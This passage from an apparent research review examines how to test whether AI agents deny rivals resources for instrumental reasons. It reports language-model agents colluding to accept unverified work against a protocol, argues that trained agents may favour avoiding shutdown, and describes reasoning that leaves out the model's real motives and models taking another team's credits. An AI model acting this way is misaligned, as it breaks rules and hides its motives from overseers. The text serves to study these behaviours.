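| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. For example, with γ = 0.1 and no blocking, H's POWER at one cell was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, where A had more choices.

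When the agents could block each other, short-sighted agents both did worse side by side, and their shared interest in keeping apart weakened the conflict. Far-sighted agents had more to gain from blocking. The maze has a dead-end corridor at the top right, and A's POWER was highest when H was inside it and A was close enough to trap H. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed signs of this only above a discount factor of about 0.9, but they don't show the data. The observation fits Turner and colleagues' conjecture about far-sighted agents, which Thorstad criticises.

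But the rewards in this experiment are independent only in the statistical sense. The researchers drew a separate reward for every *pair* of positions, so A's reward in a given cell changes when H moves, and the rewards aren't independent under the definition used for the reward audit. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, the correlations in the first column would have been exactly zero, because agents that can share a cell couldn't have affected each other at all, and across all 961 pairs of positions, one agent's position gives no information about the other's. Trapping H is probably valuable partly because the rewards depend on H's position, so an agent that controls where H goes can choose among more rewards. Drawing one reward per cell for each agent, while keeping the blocking rule, would show how much of the trap's value remains without that dependence.

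A also has an unusual advantage, because H can't adapt to it. A rival that kept learning might stay out of the dead end.

The policies are computed to be optimal, so they show which positions are useful for an average goal, not what trained networks do. A's POWER is high where it *could* trap H, but the published figures don't record how often it does. The calculation is still a good way to prepare a test with held-out goals. For each candidate goal, the experimenter computes A's best return with and without the option of trapping H. Sorting the goals by the difference separates those for which denial helps from those for which it doesn't, without relying on intuition.

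### From optimal policies to trained agents

Training rules out most of the goals an agent could have if its goal were drawn at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. They then ask how an agent with a goal from this set would behave in a situation unlike any it has met, where it can shut down or carry on.

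The argument works by swapping rewards. Suppose the agent can either shut down for a single reward of 0.9 or move to a state where it can stay forever and receive 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 0.2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.4, so the agent shuts down. If the rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.2 and staying is worth 1.8, so the agent stays. Neither state occurred in training, so both reward functions fit the training data equally well. Therefore, for each compatible goal that favours shutdown, another favours avoiding it. If the agent can keep returning to any of n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

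Krakovna and Kramar convert a share of goals into a probability by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that every compatible goal is equally likely. They also assume nonnegative rewards, a high enough discount factor and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. They call for work on how likely these assumptions are to hold. Their result is a proof about goals, and they trained no networks to test it.

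The proof doesn't easily extend to denial. An agent has only one state available after shutdown, but it still has many if it leaves the gate open. Shutting the gate lets A keep the patch as full as it likes, which it can't guarantee with B inside, but also rules out every state in which B is inside. So either choice could keep more states available, depending on the environment.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption that all goals compatible with an agent's training are equally likely. This assumption implies that training doesn't constrain behaviour in situations the agent hasn't met, but leading models learn features such as what theft is and apply them to new cases. As he puts it, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

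This objection seems right, but it doesn't settle which of the table's rules A will learn. Water resembles apples because B takes both, which favours the first rule, while stones resemble apples because both lie behind the same gate on the same patch, which favours the second. An agent that generalises smoothly could learn either rule, and the choices of the six agents with different held-out goals would show which. If those choices looked random, the assumption of equal likelihood would be closer to the truth than Thorstad expects.

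### Making the outcome worthless

An experimenter can also take away the value of what denial used to bring, rather than give A a new goal. Psychologists have used this method, called outcome devaluation, on animals for decades. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with illness. The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced pellets. As the review *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, an animal that presses to get the food should now stop, while an animal that presses out of habit should continue, because the pressing itself has not been made unattractive. Adams and Dickinson found that devaluation reduced the pressing.

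The test leaves out the pellets because even a rat pressing purely out of habit would soon learn to avoid pressing if each press delivered a pellet it disliked. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed as much as the others when no pellets came, but less when pellets came again.

Persistence is informative only if the devaluation worked. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats kept pressing the lever after devaluation but went to the food tray less often. They evidently no longer wanted the food, so the pressing was a habit. Collecting apples is A's equivalent of visiting the tray. If A is told that apples no longer count, stops collecting them and still shuts the gate on B, the denial has persisted after losing its purpose. If A also keeps collecting apples, it may not have registered the change.

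Withdrawing all reward creates another problem. If A can't earn points whatever it does, shutting the gate loses it no points, so an instrumental agent has no reason to stop. A needs something else worth doing. Experiments on rats solve this with two levers that produce different foods. The rats in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* ate their fill of one food and then pressed the lever for that food less than the other lever. The experimenter could similarly put apples and water behind separate gates, give A time to shut only one, and fill its apple store to the limit beforehand. An instrumental agent should then shut the water gate.

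*Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* scores the two-lever test with an index that suits gates equally well:

(valued − devalued)/(valued + devalued).

If A shuts the water gate in 18 episodes and the apple gate in 2, the index is (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8. If it shuts each gate ten times, the index is 0, as we would expect from a habit. An agent whose goal is to deprive B of resources would also score 0 if B needed apples and water equally, so this test can't replace the reward audit.

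An experimenter can't test a trained network just by switching the reward off, because the network chooses actions from its observations, and in most designs these don't include the reward. Once frozen, the network will behave exactly as before, so its persistence is uninformative. If training continues, the denial may fade, but only as a habit would when it is no longer rewarded. The network therefore needs an input that indicates what is valuable, such as the sample of the good or a gauge of how full its store is, and it must have learned to use that input in situations without B.

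Even an agent that passes these tests may not be reasoning from ends to means at the time. *Predictive representations* points out that the early devaluation experiments changed only the value of outcomes, so a learner with a "successor representation" could pass them too. Such a learner stores predictions about which states tend to follow each action, then combines them with the current values of those states. If A has stored the prediction that shutting the gate leads to a full patch, it can tell that shutting the gate is useful for getting water without any new planning. If the environment then starts to destroy whatever B leaves behind, an agent that plans with an up-to-date model can adjust as soon as it learns this, but a successor learner must first experience the new consequences of shutting the gate. A test that breaks the link between B's loss and A's gain can therefore separate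 the two kinds of agent, while tests with new or devalued goals can't, because they don't change what follows from an action.

### When the reward stops partway

Language-model agents usually learn about rewards from the text they are given, including a record of earlier episodes. An experimenter can therefore stop the reward halfway through and leave the record intact. The clearest example so far concerns collusion, and no agent in it loses a resource. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had pairs of agents check pieces of computer code and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent was allowed to accept only if it had received its partner's complete log. The logs ran to thousands of characters but messages were limited to 200, so the rule always required agents to reject. However, each verdict that was right about the partner's work earned 10 points, so accepting usually scored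 better than rejecting. An episode counted as collusive when both agents accepted.

Cahyono let each pair play with the reward in place until it had colluded twice, then saved the whole history. He collected 15 histories for each of three models and resumed every history several times, changing one thing each time. Because the resumed runs share the same history, differences in how the collusion began can't explain differences between them.

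| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped and the agents were told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| The reward stopped and both memories were wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of episodes that were collusive after the change*

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude either. So the reward was needed to start the collusion, but the agents' memory was enough to sustain it. GPT-6-Luna's drop to 56% could be due to chance, since only eight of its 15 histories showed less collusion than with the reward (p = 0.11).

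Results from other branches suggest that this was not a habit. When Cahyono lifted the limit on messages, so that agents could send complete logs, and planted faulty work, agents with a history of collusion accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. Agents that accepted work blindly would have accepted all of it. He also cut the histories off before the first collusion, when they consisted mostly of rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries. Almost every agent then accepted at once, as agents with no history did.

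Cahyono's explanation is that the agents had come to believe that a summary was enough evidence. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It seems to have thought the protocol was to accept. The effects of partial memory loss also fit this explanation, at least for GPT-6-Luna. Its collusion fell to 26% without the reasons given for past verdicts and to zero without the past messages. DeepSeek's collusion stayed at 99% or more in both cases, perhaps because either part of its memory was enough by itself to restore the belief.

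Penalties are harder to interpret. When agents lost 10 points, with no explanation, for accepting work without the full log, collusion stayed at 66%, 100% and 98%. But accepting correct work this way now earned 10 − 10 = 0 points, presumably the same as wrongly rejecting it, so the penalty mostly cancelled the gain from accepting without turning it into a loss. Adding a message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's rate to 19%, although the points were the same.

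### Branching a history of denial

The same method would work for studying resource denial. A language-model agent plays repeated episodes on the patch with a scripted rival, keeps its memory and receives a point for each apple. Once the agent has shut the gate in two episodes, the experimenter saves the history and resumes from it under several conditions.

| Branch | If A shuts the gate to get apples | If A has learned a taste for shutting it |
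|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Continues | Continues |
| A learns that only shells now count | Stops | Continues |
| A learns that the patch now refills without limit | Stops | Continues |
| A learns that apples are now a different colour | Continues | Continues |
| A loses its memory | Starts again once it sees the use | Stops if the taste came from the history |

The second branch replaces the reward instead of just stopping it, so A still loses something by shutting the gate. Any announcement might interrupt what A was doing or make it suspect a test, so the branch with the colour serves as a comparison. Without it, a drop after the announcement about shells could be a reaction to being told anything.

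The method depends on how agents with no history behave. Cahyono also tried it in two simulated markets, but gave up because new agents had no competitive default to return to, so he couldn't tell persistence from inertia. In a denial experiment, agents with no history should leave the gate open when shutting it is useless. Kanchi's release task would probably meet this condition, since no model interfered when the reward was independent and the payoff unstated. An experimenter could run it as a series of episodes, starting with the relative reward and a stated payoff, then switching to the independent reward with the payoff unstated. Any interference after the switch would be left over from directly rewarded competition, and would show that an agent can keep denying a rival resources after the reward for the rival's loss has gone.

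Cahyono saved only histories in which collusion formed within ten episodes, and warns that pairs that took longer to collude might stop more easily. An experiment on denial should likewise report how many agents never shut the gate. Fifteen histories is also a small sample. Even if denial stopped in all of them, the true rate of persistence could be as high as about 18%.

For a trained network, the saved history is a copy of its weights. If the network keeps learning during the experiment, Schulz and Scheuber's standard also requires copying the training procedure's running statistics and any stored experience that the procedure replays. Otherwise, a difference between two branches could come from the procedure.

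### What persistence can mean

Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states that disappear in a new conversation from states that survive because they are in the model's weights. Wiping the agents' memory always ended the collusion, so it was of the first kind and isn't an example of a preference that training has built into a network. Such a preference would survive the wipe, and only further training or direct changes to the network could remove it. An experimenter who finds that denial persists should therefore restart the agent with an empty memory, in a setting where denial is useless, before concluding which kind of persistence it is.

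If A stops shutting B out once its memory is erased, the denial may still have been a sensible response to what A remembered. If A remembers B stripping the patch, it has reason to doubt an announcement that the patch now refills. A may also have concluded from a series of rewarded episodes that the designers want it to shut the gate, much as the colluding agents apparently did with summaries. In both cases A has a false belief rather than a preference for shutting B out, and better evidence should correct it. The experimenter can let A watch the patch refill several times, or state in the prompt that an open gate is acceptable, and then see whether A still shuts B out.

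The agent's beliefs about the rival also matter. When Cahyono replaced one member of each pair with a newcomer and stopped the reward, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, while the newcomers never did. The remaining agent's behaviour therefore didn't depend on having its old partner. If A likewise keeps shutting the gate after a stranger replaces B, A is not just acting on a belief about B. But the replacement is a test of whether A has a taste for denial only if A knows that the stranger doesn't eat apples.

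## Looking inside the agent for the reason

An agent may shut the gate to a patch because it likes doing so or because it hasn't noticed that the patch refills endlessly, and behaviour alone often can't show which. An experimenter with access to the agent's neural network can check whether it represents the refilling. If it does, ignorance is a poor explanation for the denial.

A network turns an observation into an action by computing layers of numbers, called activations. An experimenter can read these numbers, or change them and see what the agent does. As of November 2026, no published study appears to have used either method to explain resource denial. But both have worked in agents that solve mazes or push boxes, so we can describe how a test of denial should work and where it could mislead.

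### Reading the value estimate

Many agents have a critic, a network or part of one that estimates future return. During training, the algorithm compares this estimate with what the agent receives to work out which actions turned out better than expected. After training, the experimenter can still run the critic on invented situations.

Suppose each agent in the blocking example has a store that holds 10 units, and both gather equally fast until their stores are full or the food runs out. A starts with an empty store. The test has five steps:

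1. Save a state in which A has just left the gate open, with 8 units on the patch and B's store empty.
2. Make a copy in which B's store is full, and change nothing else.
3. Record the critic's estimate for both.
4. Do the same with 20 units on the patch.
5. Run the simulator from all four states to find the returns that A really gets.

B takes nothing more once its store is full, so the estimates should come out like this:

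| What the reward counts | Supply 8, B's store empty | Supply 8, B's store full | Supply 20, B's store empty | Supply 20, B's store full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's gains | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| A's gains minus B's | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

*Return still to come after A leaves the gate open, without discounting*

When food is scarce, B's stock matters under both rewards, but when food is plentiful, it matters only under the relative reward. These figures assume that the relative reward counts each unit as an agent gathers it. If the reward compares the final stores instead, A's expected reward is −2 when food is scarce and B's store is full, and 0 in the other three cases. The plentiful patch then no longer separates the two rewards, so the experimenter should work out the predictions for the actual reward beforehand.

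When the critic's estimate is read also matters. Before A has decided about the gate, it can expect 7 units even if B's store is empty, because it can still shut B out. The estimate would then rise only from 7 to 8, which is easy to miss in a noisy critic. Reading the estimate after A has left the gate open avoids this problem, but an agent that always shuts the gate never reaches those states, so its critic isn't trained on them. Jamming the gate open in some training episodes would provide that training.

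If the critic's estimate of A's return depends on B's stock only under scarcity, the critic has learned that B's consumption threatens A's food supply. If the estimate also changes with B's stock under plenty, although A's actual return in the simulator does not, the estimate is wrong. A might then deny B food for a mistaken instrumental reason.

However, the critic doesn't choose A's actions. The policy does, and it may contain different information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an overview from 2026, explains that the policy needs features that help it choose actions, while the critic needs features that help it predict returns. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that one shared representation generally can't be optimal for both. So A could have an accurate critic and a policy that shuts any gate it sees. (The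 gap is smaller in Q-learning, where the agent acts by picking the action with the highest estimate.)

The critic also learns only from the rewards the code gives, so its estimate may not reflect a learned preference for denial that has no reward term behind it. A high estimate for a shut gate doesn't show whether the shut gate is a means or an end, because the estimate, like behaviour, reflects only the total of immediate and later rewards. Separating out the immediate reward would just repeat the audit.

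### Probes for stock, supply and plans

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to score each possible answer. For denial, the most relevant facts are how much B has stored, how much food remains and what A is about to do.

The experimenter records A's activations over many episodes, labels each moment with these facts, trains a probe for each fact and tests it on new episodes. The labels for A's plans come from what it later does. Predicting what A will do after it shuts the gate, such as collecting the apples that B would have eaten, is more useful than predicting that it will shut the gate. If a probe can predict from A's activations before it shuts the gate that it will collect those apples, then A represents the benefit of denial in advance.

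Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, decoded plans of this kind from an agent that plays Sokoban without an explicit model of the game. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there again and from which side. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction.

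These probes predicted the agent's moves far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had already computed much of what was needed to predict them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was using the time to search for a better plan.

An experiment on denial needs the same comparison with the raw observation. If A can see B's stock, a probe may find it in A's activations only because it was in the input. Hiding B's stock would be more informative, because A would then have to infer it from watching B eat.

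Agents with memory can learn hidden facts about others in this way. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents to make soup with partners that worked at different speeds on two jobs. The agent could tell its partner which job to do but couldn't see the partner's speeds. Probes read those speeds from the agent's memory more accurately as the episode went on, but did much worse on agents that couldn't assign the jobs. Similarly, A is more likely to represent B's appetite if A has a working gate and has trained with rivals whose appetites vary.

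In another of their comparisons, one agent could assign jobs but had trained with a single partner, so it had never needed to tell partners apart. Probes still recovered new partners' speeds from its memory better than from the memory of agents that had met many partners but couldn't direct them. Some of the information was presumably a by-product of what the agent had observed. Finding B's appetite in A's memory therefore doesn't show that A uses it when deciding about the gate.

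The experimenter should probe for several targets before concluding that A ignores its rival. If the probe for B's stock fails, A may still be tracking where B is heading. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best way to represent an opponent's intention depends on the task. The opponent's next action may be the most useful thing to know in one game, and a future state of the environment in another.

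A more flexible probe can also find information that a linear one misses. In *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), two-layer probes of a poker-playing network were more accurate than linear ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that a language model stored a rough map of its grid in a nonlinear form. But a flexible probe can do some of the calculation itself, so the comparison with the raw observation is even more important.

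Probes can help identify mistakes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained probes for a driving network's own plan and for its predictions about nearby vehicles. The experimenter could similarly compare the supply that a probe decodes with the true supply. If A shuts the gate on a full patch mainly when the decoded supply is too low, it probably does so by mistake. If A shuts the gate even when the decoded supply is correct, a taste for denial becomes more likely.

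An accurate probe can find information that the agent doesn't use. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a probe that accounted for about 80% of the variation in a behaviour (R² = 0.795), although the direction it found in the activations had no causal effect on that behaviour. To show that A uses what it represents, the experimenter has to change the representation and check whether A's behaviour changes.

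### Changing the supply inside the network

In this test, the patch really holds 8 units, but the experimenter edits A's activations so that they represent 20. The procedure is:

1. Find the activations that carry the supply, using the probe's weights or the average difference between scenes with 8 and 20 units.
2. In new episodes with 8 units, shift these activations to their usual values for 20 units, and repeat this at each step until A has dealt with the gate.
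3. Make the opposite change in episodes with 20 units.
4. Repeat both with random changes of equal size.

A second test is to edit A's representation of B's stock in the same way. If A represents B's store as full, A should have no reason to shut the gate, whether its goal is to get more food or to make B gain less.

| Change to A's activations, with a real supply of 8 | A wants more food | A wants B to gain less | A shuts any gate |
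|---|---|---|---|
| Supply appears to be 20 | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| B's store appears full | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Random change of equal size | Continues | Continues | Continues |

*Whether A should keep shutting the gate*

The best-known precedent for such an edit involves a network that solves mazes. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, who also ran the keys-and-chests experiment, trained it to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes ignored it and went to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) identified 11 channels, or grids of activations, that tracked the cheese's location. Replacing the activations in these channels with those from another maze changed the network's preferred action at a key junction in 40% of cases when the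 cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

Setting just one of the network's 32,768 activations to a high value could also redirect it. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But this didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese was more effective than any edit, so the network probably had other ways to track it. A denial experiment could fail for the same reason. If A also represents the supply in activations that the experimenter hasn't found, it may keep shutting the gate because those activations still indicate scarcity.

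Mini and colleagues also transplanted activations from mazes with the cheese in the same location, and this control is worth copying. Transplanting activations from another episode with a supply of 8 should leave A's denial unchanged. If the denial often changes, the transplant is disrupting more than the represented supply.

Bush and colleagues edited plans rather than goals. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route and normally took the short one. They then edited the agent's activations to represent a plan that never stepped on the short route and started along the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. In another 200 levels, they made it push a box along the longer route in 56–81% of cases.

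Random edits of similar size also produced the long walk in about 30% of cases on average, but the results varied widely between the five random sets. For the third layer, the mean was 27.8% and the standard deviation 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have worked in more than two thirds of cases. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route was sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. A single random control could therefore be badly misleading, and a denial experiment should use dozens.

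*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes how to make these controls by drawing a random direction and scaling it to the length of the targeted edit. With 2,048 activations, the random direction will be almost unrelated to the targeted one, but with only 32 per square, as in the Sokoban agent, the two will typically overlap by about 0.18, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The experimenter should therefore remove the overlap in a small network.

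If neither the targeted edit nor the random one changes A's denial, the edit may not have worked. For example, in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of the activations predicted how firmly a model had settled on an action, with a rank correlation of 0.77, though length alone gave 0.64. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. The researchers knew of no direction that could steer this model, so the failure may be due more to their edits than to how the model makes decisions.

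To study denial, the experimenter can first test the edit on A alone. Suppose A normally goes for distant apples early when food is scarce but eats the nearest ones when it is plentiful. The edit should produce the same change in foraging. If it does, and A still shuts the gate when B returns, its denial probably doesn't depend on how much food it represents as available. A should also gather food as well as usual under the edit, since an agent impaired by the edit might leave the gate open by accident.

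An agent that has learned to shut the gate whenever it sees few apples would also stop shutting it under the supply edit. Editing the plan might avoid this problem, which is again that of two habits and a cue. If the probes show that A plans to shut the gate and then collect the apples B would have eaten, the experimenter could add the representation of "never" to the squares where those apples lie, as Bush and colleagues did with the short route. If A is shutting the gate to get those apples, it should now leave the gate open. An agent that follows a cue should still shut it, because apples look as scarce as before.

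A change in the first decision also changes the rest of the episode. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) therefore had language models replay whole games with edited activations. The models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and exchanged a message before each one. The researchers found a direction that separated activations following messages about mutual benefit from activations following messages that put the sender first. When they removed this direction from a late layer of one model, players switched actions between rounds 70% of the time, up from 6%. The model still made each choice confidently, so the edit hadn't just made it choose at random. But the researchers didn't test removing random directions, so removing a different direction might have had a similar effect.

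Other researchers have changed how generous a model is. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model with $100 to share gave away $15 on average, and up to $55 when the researchers added a direction associated with altruism. Steering in the opposite direction didn't reliably make it more selfish. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that swaps selected activations between a generous and a selfish persona to see whether giving rises in one and falls in the other.

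These methods might reduce denial without explaining it. A model that becomes generous enough may leave the gate open regardless of whether it used to shut it for food, for rank or out of habit. Editing a particular belief, such as how much food is left, is more informative because the explanations predict different responses to the edit.

### The reasons that language models give

Experimenters usually can't read or edit the activations of commercial language models, but they can often read what the model writes before it acts. This can suggest motives that would be hard to guess from behaviour. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), agents had to clean a river so that everyone could harvest apples, and over repeated trials they cleaned less. One wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Their actions alone might have suggested that they had forgotten how useful cleaning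 was. In Kanchi's release experiments, most of the interference came with a mention of the reward formula or relative standing, although Kanchi doesn't claim to have identified the internal mechanism behind it.

A stated motive gives the experimenter something specific to test, but it may not be the real cause. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its decision. Reasoning that looks sensible can therefore be unfaithful, and reasoning that contains a mistake can be faithful if the model really made that mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) divides faithfulness into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

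A common test adds a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but doesn't mention the hint, its reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 both found that models frequently do this. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a misleading hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same.

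*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites tests by Young on 12 open-weight models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how a model had been trained than on its size. An experimenter should therefore measure faithfulness for the model being studied. In a denial experiment, the hint could be B's score. If showing the score makes the model block B more often, but its reasoning still mentions only food, the reasoning is leaving out a competitive motive.

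Models may also leave out some considerations more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same happens with motives, a model might mention the considerations it rejects more readily than those it acts on. If a model never stated a wish to harm B, that would then be only weak evidence that it has no such wish.

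*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings from 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it. An experiment could use this by making the benefit of denial hard to calculate, with several supplies that refill at different rates. If the model then blocks B only when blocking is beneficial, it probably relies on its written reasoning. If the payoff were simple, the model could decide first and write a justification afterwards.

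The experimenter can also test a stated reason by changing the factor that the model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies, as *Position* (2026) describes. Suppose a model writes that it is cancelling B's job because only one machine is free. The experimenter reruns the situation with ten free machines. If the model still cancels the job, the shortage wasn't the whole reason. If it stops, the shortage mattered, but it might have mattered because it made B easier to beat. The experiment therefore still needs an independent reward.

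Another test is to delete the sentence that states the motive, or replace it with a different one, and let the model continue. If the model's action never changes, the sentence probably wasn't necessary for the action. The edit should come early, because *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that, in one test, corrupted steps stopped affecting the answer about 70–85% of the way through the reasoning.

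With an open-weight model, probes can show when the decision forms. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, where a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. The experimenter can train a probe to predict, before the model writes its first word, whether it will deny B the resource. If the probe is nearly always right, the written reasons probably came after the decision. They might still describe it correctly if the network had already used the same facts without writing them down. The experimenter could test this by editing those facts in the activations before the writing starts.

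## Combining the tests into a convincing experiment

None of the tests described so far rules out every alternative explanation of denial. An agent that stops shutting the gate on a plentiful patch might only be responding to the number of apples in view, and an agent that denies its rival water might shut every gate it sees. A convincing experiment combines the tests so that every explanation except one fails in at least one condition. To persuade a sceptic, the experimenter should write down what each explanation predicts before seeing any results.

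In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on "scheming" by AI systems, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers recorded the most impressive signs without asking how often such signs would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues recommend control conditions and explicit null hypotheses, and suggest pre-registration and adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together. In a study of resource denial, a sceptic could choose some of the conditions and agree to the predictions in the table below.

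### A complete protocol

The protocol builds on the blocking example, in which each agent can gather at most 10 units and A gives up one unit to block B.

1. Train 20 agents with an independent reward and 20 with a relative one, each in its own training run beside a copy of the same frozen rival. Audit both rewards. Vary the goal (collecting apples, wood or shells) and vary the supply from 4 to 24 units, leaving out 8 and 20.
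2. Teach every agent, while it is alone, that a red light means that shutting the gate destroys half of the food.
3. Freeze the agents. Test each one beside the rival with a supply of 8 or 20 and the light on or off. With the two rewards, this makes eight conditions.
4. Test the same agents with goods they have never had to collect, including some that B also takes and some that B ignores.
5. Edit the agents' internal representation of the supply, and check whether blocking changes as it does when the supply really changes.

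With a language model, the prompt describes the reward, and the experimenter varies the starting situation instead of training new agents.

| Why A blocks | Scarce, light off | Scarce, light on | Plentiful, light off | Plentiful, light on | New good that B takes | New good that B ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get more for itself | Blocks | Shares | Shares | Shares | Blocks | Shares |
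| The audit missed a reward for B's loss | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Shares |
| The same, but with a weight of only 0.15 | Blocks | Shares | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Shares |
| It likes blocking | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| It blocks whenever goods look scarce | Blocks | Blocks | Shares | Shares | Blocks | Blocks |
| It learned when to block for each training good separately | Blocks | Shares | Shares | Shares | Shares | Shares |

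*What agents trained with an independent reward should do. Each new good is scarce and is the only good on the patch, and the light is off.*

The table leaves out accidents, which should be about equally common in all six conditions, and role-play, which should depend more on the story in the prompt.

Blocking raises the score of agents with the relative reward by 7, 3, 9 and 9 points in the first four conditions, so they should block in all four, and they serve as a capability control. If they don't block, something in the experiment prevents blocking, and the experimenter should fix it before interpreting why other agents don't block.

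### Why no single condition is enough

Every agent in the table blocks when food is scarce and the light is off, so even a 100% blocking rate in that condition would not show why an agent blocks. Each of the other conditions rules out different explanations. For example, turning the light on identifies the agent that merely responds to scarcity, and introducing a new good that B takes identifies the agent that learned about each good separately.

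The first four conditions can be reduced to one number by subtracting how much the light lowers blocking when food is plentiful from how much it lowers blocking when food is scarce. Suppose an instrumental agent facing scarcity blocks in 90% of episodes without the light and 6% with it, and that the rates under plenty are 5% and 7%. The light then lowers blocking by 84 percentage points under scarcity and raises it by 2 under plenty, so the agent scores 86. An agent that likes blocking would score about zero. But an agent with a weight of 0.15 on B's loss would score about as high as the instrumental one, because it blocks in every condition except when food is scarce and the light is on. The experimenter therefore has to check that the rate is low in every condition where blocking is useless.

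The internal test has the same predictions as the plentiful conditions, but it also rules out crowding and walking distance as explanations for the result. Making the resource plentiful changes both, whereas a successful edit changes only A's representation of the supply.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) applied a similar logic to shortcuts in office work. It gave ten language models seven tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the models took it in about 17 of 210 runs if it was useful and in about one if it was useless. Permission was the same in both variants, so it can't explain the difference. When the rules forbade the shortcut, blocking the official procedure raised use of the shortcut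 from 4 to 37 runs in 210.

This is good evidence that usefulness matters, but it isn't evidence of instrumental denial. The model moved the other team's credits to use them for its own task, which is taking rather than denial. The design also changed one factor at a time, mostly from a common baseline, so it can't show whether usefulness matters only under scarcity. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

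### What would count as a positive result

A sceptic could reasonably ask for all of the following:

- The audit finds that A's reward doesn't depend on B's result, on the act of blocking or on A's unused stock.
- Every act of denial loses A something, so that pointless denial can't persist merely because it is free.
- When denial is useful, A deprives B of much more than a take-only agent that blocks at random moments would.
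- When denial is useless, A blocks about as rarely as it makes other pointless moves with the same penalty.
- The pattern recurs with several unrelated goods that A never trained on.
- With a language model, the pattern survives changes of wording.

For the last of these, Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model given conflicting instructions about shutting down seems menacing, although its position is formally equivalent to that of a model given conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. Researchers could therefore test whether the behaviour also occurs under a harmless cover story. For denial, they could replace the apples with meeting rooms that two assistants are booking for their teams.

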